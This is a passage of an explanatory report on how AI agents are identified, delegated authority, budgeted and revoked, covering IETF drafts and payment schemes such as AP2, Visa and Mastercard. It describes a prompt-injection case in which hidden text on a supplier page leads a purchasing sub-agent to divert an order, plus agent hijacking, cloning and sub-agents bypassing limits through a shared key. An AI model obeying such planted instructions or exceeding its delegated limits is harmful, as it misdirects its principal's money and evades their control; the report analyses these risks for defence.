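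Descriptions are harder to compare than amounts of money. If one credential is limited to "office supplies" and the next to "printer accessories and small electronics", software cannot reliably decide whether the second is a subset of the first. According to Otsuka and colleagues, services cannot enforce attenuation in practice because they lack a shared vocabulary for such descriptions and a widely used token format that carries the whole chain.

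South and colleagues suggest a way for agents to negotiate the meaning of limits written in plain English. In their example, a project-management agent called Alice sends an accounting agent called Bob a request for financial data, with a plain-English description of the request's limits. Bob replies with a structured interpretation that allows read-only access to one named dataset, and only to the columns for total amount and vendor name. The user or Alice approves this version, and the system logs it. This step gives the approver a chance to notice a misreading before Bob acts, but if the approver is Alice, one language model is checking another's reading of an ambiguous sentence.

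Attenuation also sets only an upper bound on the permissions an agent can delegate. An agent can pass on all its permissions and still satisfy the formula, because every set is a subset of itself. Zhou and Zhang note that some systems use a model to choose which permissions a task needs. The cryptography then prevents later agents from adding permissions, but it cannot remove unnecessary ones that the model included at the start. A principal who wants tighter control has to forbid further delegation or limit the number of delegation steps.

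### Budgets that sub-agents share

Suppose the purchasing agent starts a second sub-agent, for furniture, and gives each sub-agent a total budget of €3,000. Each credential is narrower than the parent's, since €3,000 is less than €5,000. Each sub-agent can place three orders of €800 and one of €600 without breaking any of its limits. If both do, they spend €6,000 in total, which is more than the parent's €5,000 budget.

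If T is the parent's budget and b₁ and b₂ are the sub-agents' budgets, comparing each credential with its parent establishes only that

b₁ ≤ T and b₂ ≤ T

while the firm needs

b₁ + b₂ ≤ T

No seller can check the second condition, because a seller who receives the printer sub-agent's chain does not see the furniture sub-agent's. The same problem arises without sub-agents, since the purchasing agent could place a €1,000 order with each of six sellers, all of whom would see a valid credential and an order within the limit. A seller can check a per-order limit from the credential and the order alone, but checking a total requires a record of every other order.

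The simplest remedy is to divide the money in advance, with €2,500 for each sub-agent. This needs no shared record, but it gives up some of the flexibility Marta granted. If the furniture sub-agent spends only €1,000 and the printer sub-agent needs €3,000, the printer sub-agent will run out even though the firm has money left. The firm also has to trust the purchasing agent to divide the budget correctly and not to start a third sub-agent with another €2,500.

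*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol, designed for the identity company ChainIT, that keeps the shared record instead. It works roughly as follows.

1. The agent proposes an exact transaction, including the payer, payee, destination, amount and currency, and the system computes a hash of it.
2. The system checks the proposal against the agent's authority and the company's rules.
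3. A ledger reserves the amount out of what remains of the budget.
4. The system issues a credential that works once, for this transaction only, and expires within seconds or minutes.
5. The software that connects to the bank or card network recomputes the hash from the actual payment instruction. If it matches, the software uses up the credential and submits the payment.

The reservation has to be atomic: the ledger checks the balance and subtracts the amount in one operation that no other request can interrupt. Suppose the two sub-agents have spent €3,800 in total, leaving €1,200, and both propose an €800 order at the same moment. If each only reads the balance before ordering, both orders go through and the total reaches €5,400, which is over the €5,000 limit. With atomic reservation, the first request reduces the balance to €400 and the second fails because too little is left.

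Blackburn and colleagues give a similar example, in which two $4,000 payments arrive together when an agent has $5,000 of its monthly allowance left. The ledger processes them one at a time and approves only one. Both payments come from a single agent that may not delegate further, so the paper does not work through an example with sub-agents. The same ledger should work for sub-agents, as long as all their orders draw on one balance.

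The paper presents a design by five ChainIT executives and reports no tests. Bounded Agents, a separate system covered by Zhou and Zhang, also tracks budgets and past actions. Its guarantee that permitted actions stay safe in combination assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time. Both designs therefore need every request to pass through a central point, which must be online for an agent to spend.

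Failures make the accounting harder. If the connection to the bank drops after the system submits a payment, the system can't tell whether the money has moved. The protocol requires it to find out before retrying, since it might otherwise pay twice. The reservation presumably stays in place in the meantime, so a slow bank could prevent the second sub-agent from using unspent money.

A ledger also protects the firm only where payments have to go through it. A seller may accept the sub-agent's credential, ship a €900 chair and send an invoice later, all without checking the ledger. The firm's payment system may then refuse to pay, but the firm may still legally owe the money.

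### Sub-agents that share a key

All of this assumes that each sub-agent has its own key. Sharing the parent's key is quicker to set up because the parent already has credentials, but it lets the sub-agent bypass its own limits. A printer sub-agent with the purchasing agent's key can present the purchasing agent's credential, and its €900 order will pass as an order from an agent with a €1,000 limit.

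The seller cannot tell that anything unusual has happened, and Marta cannot tell afterwards from the signature which agent placed the order. The firm's logs may show which one did, but Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, warns that whoever runs an agent can alter the log the agent keeps of itself, which makes such logs weak evidence for an outsider in dispute with the firm.

OAuth has a related weakness even when nobody shares keys carelessly. It identifies the "client", the registered application, which may run several agents. Sharif notes that the audit trail records the client and that revocation shuts off the client and every agent in it. The draft therefore requires copies of the same agent running at the same time to have separate identities.

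*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, requires each agent to have exactly one identifier and a short-lived credential that ties that identifier to a cryptographic key. It calls fixed access keys an "antipattern" for agents because they carry no identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

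In *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), Carleton of Anthropic proposes a more specific arrangement for companies that host many agents. The hosting platform gives each agent an identifier, which it never reassigns, and a signed statement, which the agent exchanges for access to a service. The service has to establish trust in the platform only once and can then recognise thousands of individual agents, but it has to rely on the platform to identify each one correctly.

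Separate keys are useful only if neither agent can access the other's private key. The sub-agent should generate its own key pair and give the parent only the public half, because a parent that creates both halves can sign as its sub-agent. If the two run under the same account on one computer, each can probably read the other's files, so separate signatures would prove little about which of them acted.

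### What a valid chain leaves open

Even if every agent has its own key, every delegation step narrows the authority, and the sub-agent's €750 order is within the budget, Marta may never have wanted that order.

Machine-readable limits work well for things that software can list, such as folders, sellers or amounts, but less well for open-ended tasks. South and colleagues propose that the user write instructions in plain language, a model translate them into formal rules, and the user review the result. In their example, a user lets an agent work in the folders for "projectAlpha" but not in the financial ones, and the model produces a policy that names the permitted and forbidden folders. They concede that reviewers can miss subtle translation errors, especially in long policies, and that people who receive too many approval requests start agreeing without reading them. A signed delegation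 token records the rules that Marta approved, which may differ from what she meant. She may have asked for "the usual toner", for example, and received cartridges for a printer the firm no longer owns.

Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can keep following its parent's old plan after the parent has changed it. If the purchasing agent finds a cheaper supplier, the printer sub-agent may keep ordering from the old one until its credential expires or someone revokes it.

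Prompt injection does more damage to attribution. An attacker hides instructions in text that an agent is likely to read. For example, a supplier's web page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that instructs purchasing agents to send their next order to a warehouse in another city. The sub-agent reads the page, changes the delivery address and signs the order with its own key. The order passes every check because the right agent placed it and its type and amount are permitted. Otsuka and colleagues call this puppeteering, and they find that identity systems cannot detect that someone else has taken control of the agent.

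The chain still leads to Marta's firm, which is useful because the firm has the logs and can find out which page the agent had read. But the person who wrote the hidden line does not appear in the chain. Hijacking somebody's agent can be more convenient for an attacker than using a straw principal, since it requires no stolen passport or payment to a frontman. A firm that regrets an order could also blame an injection that never happened. To judge the claim, an investigator would need a trustworthy record of what the agent read as well as what it signed.

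Several designs limit the damage. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, so a malicious page cannot get the model to reveal them, but the software around the model still signs the orders that the model chooses. The protocol from Blackburn and colleagues requires a human to approve the exact transaction when an agent proposes a new payee or a changed destination, which would probably catch the diverted toner if the approver read the address. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, which checks where sensitive values came from. It could accept a delivery address from the firm's records and refuse one from a supplier's web page. All of these designs restrict what a hijacked agent can do, but they will not stop an attacker who stays within the restrictions.

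A valid signature also doesn't show that only the sub-agent has its key. Otsuka and colleagues describe hundreds of copies of an agent presenting the same credential, for instance to cast many votes or inflate a reputation score. Secure hardware makes this harder, but it will still run an agent compromised by prompt injection, and Otsuka and colleagues think an attacker could replicate the protected environment on other machines. Kasselman and colleagues encourage hardware protection where it is available but do not require it. An intruder inside the legitimate program can also use a protected key without copying it, which Blackburn and colleagues list among their protocol's remaining risks.

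### Standards after IETF 127

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and most drafts never become standards. A draft carries more weight once a working group adopts it, which means the group has agreed to develop the text. Kasselman and colleagues drafted the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a framework that treats an agent as a "workload", an engineering term for a running program. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues described AIMS as an individual submission whose security section contained only a note that it still had to be written. By 9 September, the working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

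AIMS combines existing standards and defines no new protocol. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from the team behind AIMS, says the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap, because engineers kept reinventing tools that companies already use on a very large scale. Otsuka and colleagues provide some evidence for this, reporting that the payments company Block already runs the main components together in production.

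Otsuka and colleagues nevertheless conclude that engineering alone will not close the gaps they found. They name five:

- **Intent:** no technology can prove that an agent's reasoning is its own and not the result of an injection.
- **Recursive delegation:** no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised an action three or four steps down a chain.
- **Identity integrity:** credentials stay valid when somebody hijacks or clones an agent.
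- **Governance:** organisations cannot see much of what their agents do, and strict identity rules push some users towards unapproved tools.
- **Sustainability:** nobody has established what it would cost, in computing and energy, to verify very large numbers of agents.

The two views conflict less than they appear to. For a single step from a user to an agent inside one company, the parts exist and mostly need to be assembled. Recursive delegation across companies still lacks an agreed format, although the cryptography seems to allow one. The intent gap is a different kind of problem, because no combination of signatures can show why a model chose an action.

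Deployment is also well behind the drafts. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 24.4% of organisations said they could fully see which of their agents were communicating with each other. In April 2026, Sharif examined more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside services, and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity verification, message signing or protection against replayed messages. Many public tools, such as weather lookups, may not need them. MCP also has a more general problem, which Otsuka and colleagues describe. A tool call carries no verifiable reference to the consent that justified it, so even a complete delegation chain can break at this last step.

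Another group at the IETF wants to standardise the records that agents leave. In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) requested a session on tracing agents that act for users across several services and organisations. The IETF declined the request in July, but AUDIT got a session at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco in November. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from May, describes the aim as reconstructing everything from the user's original intent to the final action, including delegations that change along the way. Such records could help Marta's firm show that a web page had diverted its order, if the seller and every agent in the chain kept compatible logs.

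The debate over whether identifiers refer to software or to one running copy took place at the same meeting, in a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups. Flanagan asks what the service at the other end needs to know when an agent creates a sub-agent, and argues that not everyone in a transaction needs every answer. The seller of the toner may need to know only that somebody it can hold to the bargain has authorised an order of up to €800. An investigator looking into a diverted delivery would also want to know which sub-agent placed the order, which agent started it and what both had read.

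## Revoking an agent's authority

If Marta's firm finds out that a web page diverted its toner order, it will want to stop the printer sub-agent before the next order. Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. A credential's digital signature still verifies after revocation, so a seller that checks only signatures and expiry dates will keep accepting the sub-agent. The firm therefore has to either tell every seller that might deal with the agent that the credential has been revoked, or issue credentials that expire quickly.

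### Ways to cancel a credential

The simplest method is to issue credentials that last only minutes and keep renewing them. To revoke an agent's authority, the issuer stops renewing its credential, and the seller only has to compare the expiry time with its clock. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegation between agents, has no revocation checks in its first version and relies on tokens that last under an hour. Short lifetimes make more work for the issuer, which must supply 288 five-minute credentials to an agent that runs all day. If the renewal service fails, sellers don't have to do anything, but every honest agent loses its authority within five minutes.

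An issuer can also publish a list of credential statuses. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a format for such lists, which the IETF was preparing for publication in November 2026. The issuer gives each credential a position in a long string of bits, and the value at that position shows whether the credential is valid, revoked or suspended. The seller downloads the list, verifies its signature, checks that it is current and is the one the credential refers to, and reads the value. One list can cover millions of credentials, and the issuer cannot see which one the seller looked up.

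Sellers keep a copy of the list between updates, so a short outage makes no difference. Once the copy expires, they must stop relying on it. The draft recommends, but does not require, that they then reject any credential whose status they cannot establish, so a seller that wants the sale can still accept the credential and take the risk.

With a live check, the seller asks the issuer on every call whether the agent's credential is still valid. A cancellation then takes effect at once, but each check adds a delay and shows the issuer where the agent is doing business. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) judges the delay acceptable in most cases. An outage at the issuer is more serious than it is with a list, because the seller must either turn away every agent from that issuer or accept agents it cannot check.

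The firm can also cancel a key further up the chain. Cancelling the sub-agent's key disables every credential issued to it, and cancelling Marta's root identity disables everything that depends on her. Sellers still need a list or a live check to learn of the cancellation, with the same consequences in an outage, and they must check every link in the chain. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a way to rely less on these checks. The agent's keys sit in secure hardware, and the software managing them subscribes to notices from the firm's identity provider. When a cancellation notice arrives, the software destroys the keys so that the agent can no longer sign anything. If the notice service is down, the keys remain usable until something else disables them.

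### How many actions get through

Suppose a thief takes control of an agent. The number of actions the thief can take before revocation stops the agent is

actions after a compromise = r × (d + T)

where r is the number of actions per second, d is the number of seconds until somebody detects the problem, and T is the remaining life of the credential or the delay in checking its status, also in seconds. For an agent that takes two actions a second and a theft that the firm detects after ten minutes (r = 2, d = 600), the results are:

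| Method | T (seconds) | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour credential | 3,600 | 8,400 |
| Five-minute credential | 300 | 1,800 |
| Live check on every call | 0 | 1,200 |

These are worst cases, in which the agent renewed its credential just before the firm noticed. On average, half the credential's life would remain, and the one-hour credential would allow 4,800 actions. A status list that sellers refresh only every 12 hours would allow up to 87,600 actions.

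Shortening the credentials' lifetime from one hour to five minutes prevents 6,600 unauthorized actions, and switching from five-minute credentials to a live check prevents only another 600. The firm could prevent the same 600 by keeping the five-minute credentials and detecting the theft in five minutes instead of ten. If nobody notices the theft for ten hours, even a live check lets through 72,000 actions.

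*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that expiry times work poorly for fast agents and suggests limiting the number of operations instead. A credential good for 100 orders allows at most 100, however late the firm reacts. But someone has to count the orders across all sellers, which requires a shared ledger, as a shared budget does. A simple count also treats all actions alike, although one bank transfer can do more harm than thousands of price lookups. A relying party might sensibly use a revocation list for the lookups and a live check for the transfer.

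### When a revoked agent keeps working

The formula assumes that services reject the agent once T has passed. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a revocation notice is blocked before it reaches a gateway, which admits or refuse an agent's calls to tools. They set up two servers that received revocation notices and each passed them on to four gateways, then blocked one server from reaching its gateways. That server still acknowledged and stored every notice, so the revocation appeared to the issuer to have worked. Of the 225 calls in the test, 112 went to the blocked server's gateways, which admitted all of them. Each of those calls changed a file or a database.

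The result was identical in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. It follows from how the researchers divided the calls, so it does not show how often notices are blocked in practice. The researchers also tested a working AI agent that chose each step after seeing the last result. Gateways that had applied the notice refused all 31 calls the agent made after revocation. In the runs with a blocked notice, 344 calls got through and produced 145 changes. The researchers would count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check of the files and databases finds no further changes.

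Work that an agent has already set in motion is harder to stop. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that leaves a message in another provider's queue and makes a reservation there. Even after the agent's owner cancels the task, revokes the credential and sees the agent's process exit, the provider's software can still pick up the message and complete the reservation. Zhu and Wang propose that the service making the final change have a "fence" that refuses anything that depends on the cancelled authority. In their small set of tests, an action scheduled before the cancellation went through in three runs without a fence and failed in two runs with one.

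Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's authority does not recall information the agent has already sent. The firm may also be bound by orders the agent places after revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that at common law a principal can remain bound to a seller who has had no notice of the revocation.

### Passing a revocation down the chain

Revoking the purchasing agent's authority should also revoke the authority it passed to sub-agents. A seller that checks the status of every credential in the chain will reject those sub-agents, because one revoked credential invalidates the chain. But some sub-agents carry tokens that sellers verify offline, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes revocation in that case as "largely unsolved". The firm has no clear way to reach every agent that has received a token, or to know how many there are.

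Short expiry can also become less effective further down the delegation chain. Suppose credentials last five minutes and the firm stops renewing the purchasing agent's. Just before its own credential expires, the purchasing agent can issue a new one to the printer sub-agent, which can later do the same for a third agent. If sellers check only the last credential, the third agent can stay active for up to 15 minutes after the firm acted. Extending attenuation to time prevents this, because no credential may then outlast the one it came from. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a related method, heartbeat credentials, which require a sub-agent to regularly obtain fresh proof that its parent is still active. This limits the "zombie window" in which the sub-agent can keep acting after its parent is no longer active.

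An agent may also have more than one source of authority. Imagine that the firm's purchasing agent and its travel agent both send work to the same invoice-checking agent. If the firm cancels the link from the purchasing agent, the invoice agent should keep working for the travel agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that ought to lose their authority as

lost(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

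Here G is the whole network of delegations, e is the link the firm cancels, and reach(G) is the set of agents with at least one unbroken chain to a root. An agent loses its authority only if every chain to it used the cancelled link.

Cancelling everything below the link would stop the invoice agent as well, while cancelling only the agents in the firm's own registry would miss a courier company's agent that the printer sub-agent had hired. Liu, Yu and Jiang replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents, and found 320 cases in which cancelling everything below a link would have cut off an agent that still had valid authority from elsewhere. The 500 runs repeated just 25 combinations of workflow and input, so the share could be quite different in real companies.

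If the firm cancels both links to the invoice agent at the same time, the software must remove both before it looks for surviving chains. If it checks each cancellation separately, it will find each time that the other link still supports the agent, and it will not cut off any agent.

Even if the invoice agent rightly keeps its authority, it may have unfinished jobs from the purchasing agent. Zhu and Wang would let it finish such a job only if another current source of authority independently covers that job. Otherwise, the purchasing agent's cancelled authority would still have effect through an agent that someone else had authorised.

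### Revoking the agent, the principal or the issuer

Revoking a single agent works well when the principal is honest. If an agent's key leaks, the firm can cancel it, issue another and carry on. Revocation achieves little against a principal who means harm and can bind a replacement at once. Under the formula, d restarts from zero with each new agent. If sellers need ten minutes to recognise each agent as fraudulent, a fraudster who always has a replacement ready can take two actions a second for as long as the root identity lasts.

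After revoking an agent for misuse, an issuer could refuse to bind new agents to the same principal, but most designs don't specify whether it should. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of agents, treats restoring a suspended credential and issuing a new one as different operations. It leaves the decision on whether a revoked party may get a new credential to "governance and issuance policies".

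| What to revoke | What stops | Who else it hurts | How a determined principal gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | That agent and the sub-agents that depend on it | Few others | Binds another agent |
| The principal's whole set | Every agent that leads to that root identity | Customers or staff whose agents share the root | Uses a second root or a straw principal |
| The issuer | Every credential that depends on the issuer | All of its honest customers | Goes to another issuer |

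Revoking the whole set is the only option in the table that targets the dishonest principal without also affecting strangers, provided the root belongs to one person. If the travel company in Ana's example signs for all its customers' agents with one company key, cancelling that key cuts off everyone who has booked through the company. A relying party also needs a way to recognise that two agents share a root. If it can't tell this from the credentials, only the issuer or a registry can cancel the set.

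Revoking an issuer makes sense when it has been careless with its checks, because its signatures are no longer reliable evidence of who is behind an agent. Browser makers occasionally do this with the authorities that vouch for websites. When Google lost confidence in one such authority, Entrust, in 2024, its Chrome browser stopped trusting new Entrust certificates that November but accepted existing ones until they expired. This gave honest customers time to switch, but a similar grace period for agents would also let a dishonest principal keep using its existing credentials.

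### What certificates for websites and software show

Websites have faced the same problem for decades. A website's certificate is a credential that ties its key to its domain name, and browsers are the relying parties. Looker and colleagues describe revoking these certificates as difficult. Lists of revoked certificates grew too long, and live checks revealed to an outside company which sites people visited. Websites could attach a recent status report to their replies, but this gave browsers less current information.

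Most browser makers also decided to load a page when a status check got no answer, because refusing would have broken websites whenever a status service failed. An attacker who could intercept someone's connection could then block the check too, and the page would still load. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015) reports that, in tests of 30 combinations of browser and operating system, browsers often did not check for revocation, and mobile browsers never did.

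The industry has since turned to shorter lifetimes. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on rules, voted to reduce the maximum life of a web certificate. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, shut down its live status service in August 2025 and opened six-day certificates to everyone in January 2026. Revocation lists have improved too. In 2025 Firefox began sending desktop users a compact record of revoked certificates that the browser can check locally. Even six days would be far too long for an agent, which could take more than a million actions in that time at two per second.

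Software-signing certificates are a closer parallel to the problem of the dishonest principal. Publishers use them to sign programs so that Windows or macOS can identify the publisher, and criminals steal or buy these certificates. *Issued for Abuse* (2018), a study of the underground trade, notes that industry requirements from 2016 oblige certificate authorities to investigate promptly and revoke a certificate when they learn that someone has used it to sign malware.

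Revocation has been much slower in practice. In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) followed revocations of Windows software certificates from discovery to the user's computer and found failures along the way, including computers that continued to trust revoked certificates. *Code Signing*, an article about the trustworthiness of signed programs, gives an average of 171 days between discovering a bad certificate and revoking it. For agents, d therefore has to include the time between somebody noticing the problem and somebody acting on it. An agent taking two actions a second would take nearly 30 million actions in 171 days.

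Apple's more recent record is mixed. *MALET & Katalina* (2026) examined 857 revoked certificates tied to macOS malware and found a median of one day from issue to revocation, but a mean of 161 days. One in ten lasted 576 days or more, and a certificate linked to the North Korean Lazarus Group remained valid for 721 days. These times start at issue rather than first misuse, and they exclude certificates that were never revoked. Still, the median suggests quick revocation is possible at scale and that a minority of slow cases accounts for most of the delay.

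Revoking a code-signing certificate also involves choosing a revocation date. A trusted timestamp can keep a program's signature valid after the certificate has expired or been revoked, as long as the program was signed before that date. Kim and colleagues observed that if the authority picks too late a date, malware signed earlier still passes. Too early a date invalidates legitimate programs. Kotzias, Matic and colleagues found the same loophole for timestamped malware on Windows and proposed "hard revocations" to close it.

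Marta's firm would face a similar choice if a thief had used its agent's key for a week. Cancelling from today would leave the thief's orders looking genuine, but cancelling from the day of issue would cast doubt on real ones. A seller in a dispute would at least want to show that the credential was in good standing when it accepted the order. The status-list draft allows issuers to report a credential's status on past dates, but advises against doing so without strong reasons because it exposes the credential's history.

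A correct revocation also has no effect if the relying party's software ignores it. *Microsoft Defender Will Be Defended* (2022) cites a finding that Windows would load drivers signed with revoked certificates even when the revocation list was already on the computer. Some attackers also vary their certificates to evade revocation checks. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* identifies 3,484 clusters of "polymorphic" certificates and documents malware that used them this way.

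### Who may order a revocation

A principal should be able to cancel authority it has granted. In the VERA design, a revocation is valid only if the organisation that delegated the authority signs it, which stops a competitor from revoking its agents' authority. Software can also start a revocation. *Agent Authenticator* cancels a credential if the agent's hardware fails a new security check or the record of its actions has a break. Automatic triggers can detect a problem within seconds, but a faulty log could then shut down an agent that did nothing wrong.

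These arrangements do not help against a dishonest principal, who has no reason to revoke anything. A merchant can refuse to deal with an agent, but that protects only the merchant. Stopping the principal everywhere requires an issuer or registry with power over the root, which can then put an honest company out of business as easily as a fraudulent one.

China's national agent-identity system lets its registry cut off all of a principal's agents together, using a reference number that does not reveal the principal's name. He et al., writing before the system's planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, explain that merchants and platforms cannot ban a principal whose name they never learn. Agents must present fresh proof of their credentials on each call to a service that requires accountability, so the cut-off takes effect at the next such call. Services that do not require proof may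 continue to accept the agents.

Only authorised government agencies may start a blocklisting, through a formal request. The State Information Center, which holds the registry's records, has the technical ability to act alone, and only procedure forbids it. A merchant that has lost money to a principal's agents would therefore have to persuade an agency to make the request. He and colleagues call the power a "pseudonymous kill switch" and concede that much about it remains unsettled:

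- which agencies may make a request
- whether blocklisting cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones
- what appeal or remedy a blocklisted principal has
- whether anyone will publish figures on its use.

The lack of an appeal matters most to the person on the list. The registry does not know the principal's name, so an honest principal might first learn of the decision when services start refusing its agents. To contest it, the principal would probably have to give up the anonymity the system offers. Requiring a hearing before every revocation would protect such people, but a fraudulent agent that takes two actions a second could take another 172,800 during a one-day wait.

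Suspension is a middle option between the two. The status-list format has a separate value for it, so a registry could stop a principal's agents at once, give its reasons, and restore the credentials if the principal won a prompt review. *OpenAgenet* proposes recording the reason and time of every status change, along with the party's authority to make it, which would give a reviewer a record to examine. A company that depends on its agents could still lose most of its orders during a week's suspension, and would not get them back by winning the review.

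## Binding in payments, on the web and in national registration

A registry can suspend only agents registered with it, and most agents are not in any registry. Card networks, web companies and governments are building schemes to change that. Nearly all are voluntary, and they identify different parties. Google's payment protocol records a user's approval, the card networks mainly vouch for the company that supplies the agent, and a signed web request usually identifies only the operator.

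### Google's payment mandates

Online card payments are based on the assumption that a person pressed the "buy" button. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases made by an AI agent. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards such as passkeys. At the same time, Google released version 0.2, which adds support for purchases made while the user is away.

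AP2 uses delegation credentials called mandates. A checkout mandate specifies what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate specifies how much the agent may spend and from which card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either kind can be open, with conditions for a future purchase, or closed, covering one exact basket.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. Suppose the user is Ana, and the sale opens while she is asleep. Under the rules in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

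1. The agent repeats the task back to Ana and drafts two open mandates, one describing the tickets and one allowing up to $1,000 from her card. Both contain the agent's public key, so an agent without the matching private key cannot use them.
2. A "trusted surface" shows Ana the terms. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved. She approves with a fingerprint or a similar check, and the software signs both mandates.
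3. When the sale opens, the merchant puts together a basket, say two seats for $940, and signs it.
4. The agent creates two closed mandates containing a hash of the signed basket, and signs them with its own key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds Ana's card details. The provider checks the signatures and the spending limit, then returns a payment credential for this purchase.
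6. The agent gives the merchant that credential and the checkout mandates. The merchant confirms that the hash matches the basket it signed and that the basket meets Ana's conditions.
7. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the credential covers this basket and takes the money. The agent receives a receipt for the basket and another for the payment, and the credential provider gets a copy of the payment receipt.

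If Ana is awake, she can sign the closed mandates herself, so the open ones are unnecessary. AP2's specification acknowledges that an ordinary web checkout would often work just as well then. If a merchant isn't sure what she wants, perhaps because she didn't name particular seats, it can also require her to come back and confirm.

The merchant can confirm Ana's approval by checking her signature against a credential of her own or by relying on a list of trusted agent providers. With the list, the merchant relies on the provider's assurance that Ana approved the purchase. If the provider knows her only by an email address, this part of the chain is only weakly tied to her identity, although the bank that issued her card has presumably identified her.

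The payment companies see a hash of the basket instead of its contents. Someone could otherwise learn what Ana had bought by hashing likely baskets until one matched, so AP2 requires merchants to use a type of signature with a random element, which makes the hash impossible to guess from the contents alone. The agent must also show each company only the conditions set by Ana that the company needs for its check.

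A dishonest or faulty agent could try to use one open mandate twice. As with Marta's budget, two ticket sellers would each see a valid approval and a basket within the limit. AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But this rule works only if the agent obeys it, and AP2's designers treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker. A credential provider that handles both payments is better able to notice the second.

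In a dispute, the merchant or the agent can supply the checkout mandate and its receipt, and the payment companies can supply theirs. The hash of the basket links the two sets. If all the checks succeed, the records are evidence of what Ana approved, what the merchant offered and what the agent accepted. The specification does not cover how long anyone must keep these records or how an investigator would obtain them. The current version also does not cover purchases in which one shopping agent delegates to another.

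### Visa and Mastercard

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) deals with an earlier stage of the purchase, when a merchant has to decide whether to let automated traffic in. Many merchants block bots, and an agent buying for a customer can look much like a program that copies prices or tests stolen cards.

Visa first vets the companies that supply agents, in a process that Visa's *Security and Trust* calls "Know Your Agent". An approved agent then signs its requests to merchants. According to VentureBeat, merchants or the companies that run their web infrastructure check the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. A valid signature shows that the request came from an approved agent and was meant for that page of the merchant's site. It also shows whether the agent intends to browse or pay. Timestamps and a one-time value stop anyone from replaying the request.

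With the customer's consent, the agent may also pass on details such as an email address, a phone number, a loyalty number or a reference to a card the merchant already has on file. The merchant can then recognise Ana as a returning customer. Without these details, the request would show that Visa trusts the agent, but not which customer the agent is acting for.

Visa describes the signature as proof that the agent has the user's permission to act, but the signature alone does not prove this. In the sample request in Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, the agent uses its key to sign the address of the site and page, and the user signs nothing. The merchant therefore relies on the agent's supplier to have obtained Ana's permission, and on Visa to have chosen its suppliers well. An AP2 mandate backed by Ana's own credential would give the merchant her approval directly.

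Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, starts in a similar way. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) explains that Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before it can make payments on the network. The same kind of signed request then identifies the agent to the merchant. The main difference is that Mastercard's framework also covers the payment itself. A registered agent pays with an "agentic token", a temporary credential that replaces the card number and shows everyone handling the transaction that an agent was involved. The agent can enter a version of the token in the card fields of an ordinary checkout page, so a small shop doesn't have to change its website.

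Visa also offers tokens tied to particular agents, but the Trusted Agent Protocol is mainly for recognising requests. Mastercard's framework also has standard fields for the purchase instructions, including the basket, the spending limit, the period in which the agent may buy, and whether the customer was present. Fourez suggests retailers could use this record in disputes with cardholders. Retailers that choose the simplest version of the scheme would get the token without these fields.

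Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what a customer authorised. Legal Context Protocol, a site that documents legal and payment standards for agents, describes two layers. In the first, the card issuer signs a credential, valid for about a year, that links the customer's identity to a card. In the second, the customer signs the limits on a purchase. The issuer's credential is a better basis for identifying the customer than an agent company's customer list, because a bank has already had to identify the cardholder. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* labels the specification a draft, version 0.1.

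Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, presents AP2 and Verifiable Intent as complementary. AP2 defines how the parties express and pass on an authorisation, and Verifiable Intent defines how a bank or card network can check it later without relying on anyone's private logs. Both are now at FIDO, which hopes to stop rival payment companies from giving the same limits different meanings. But the card networks' registries remain separate. Visa said at the launch that its first specifications applied only to the Visa network, and each network hosts its own directory of keys, so an agent must register twice to be recognised by both.

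An agent can shop without any of this. Mastercard requires agents to register before they can use its agentic tokens, but an unregistered agent can still type Ana's ordinary card number into a checkout page.

### Signed requests on the web

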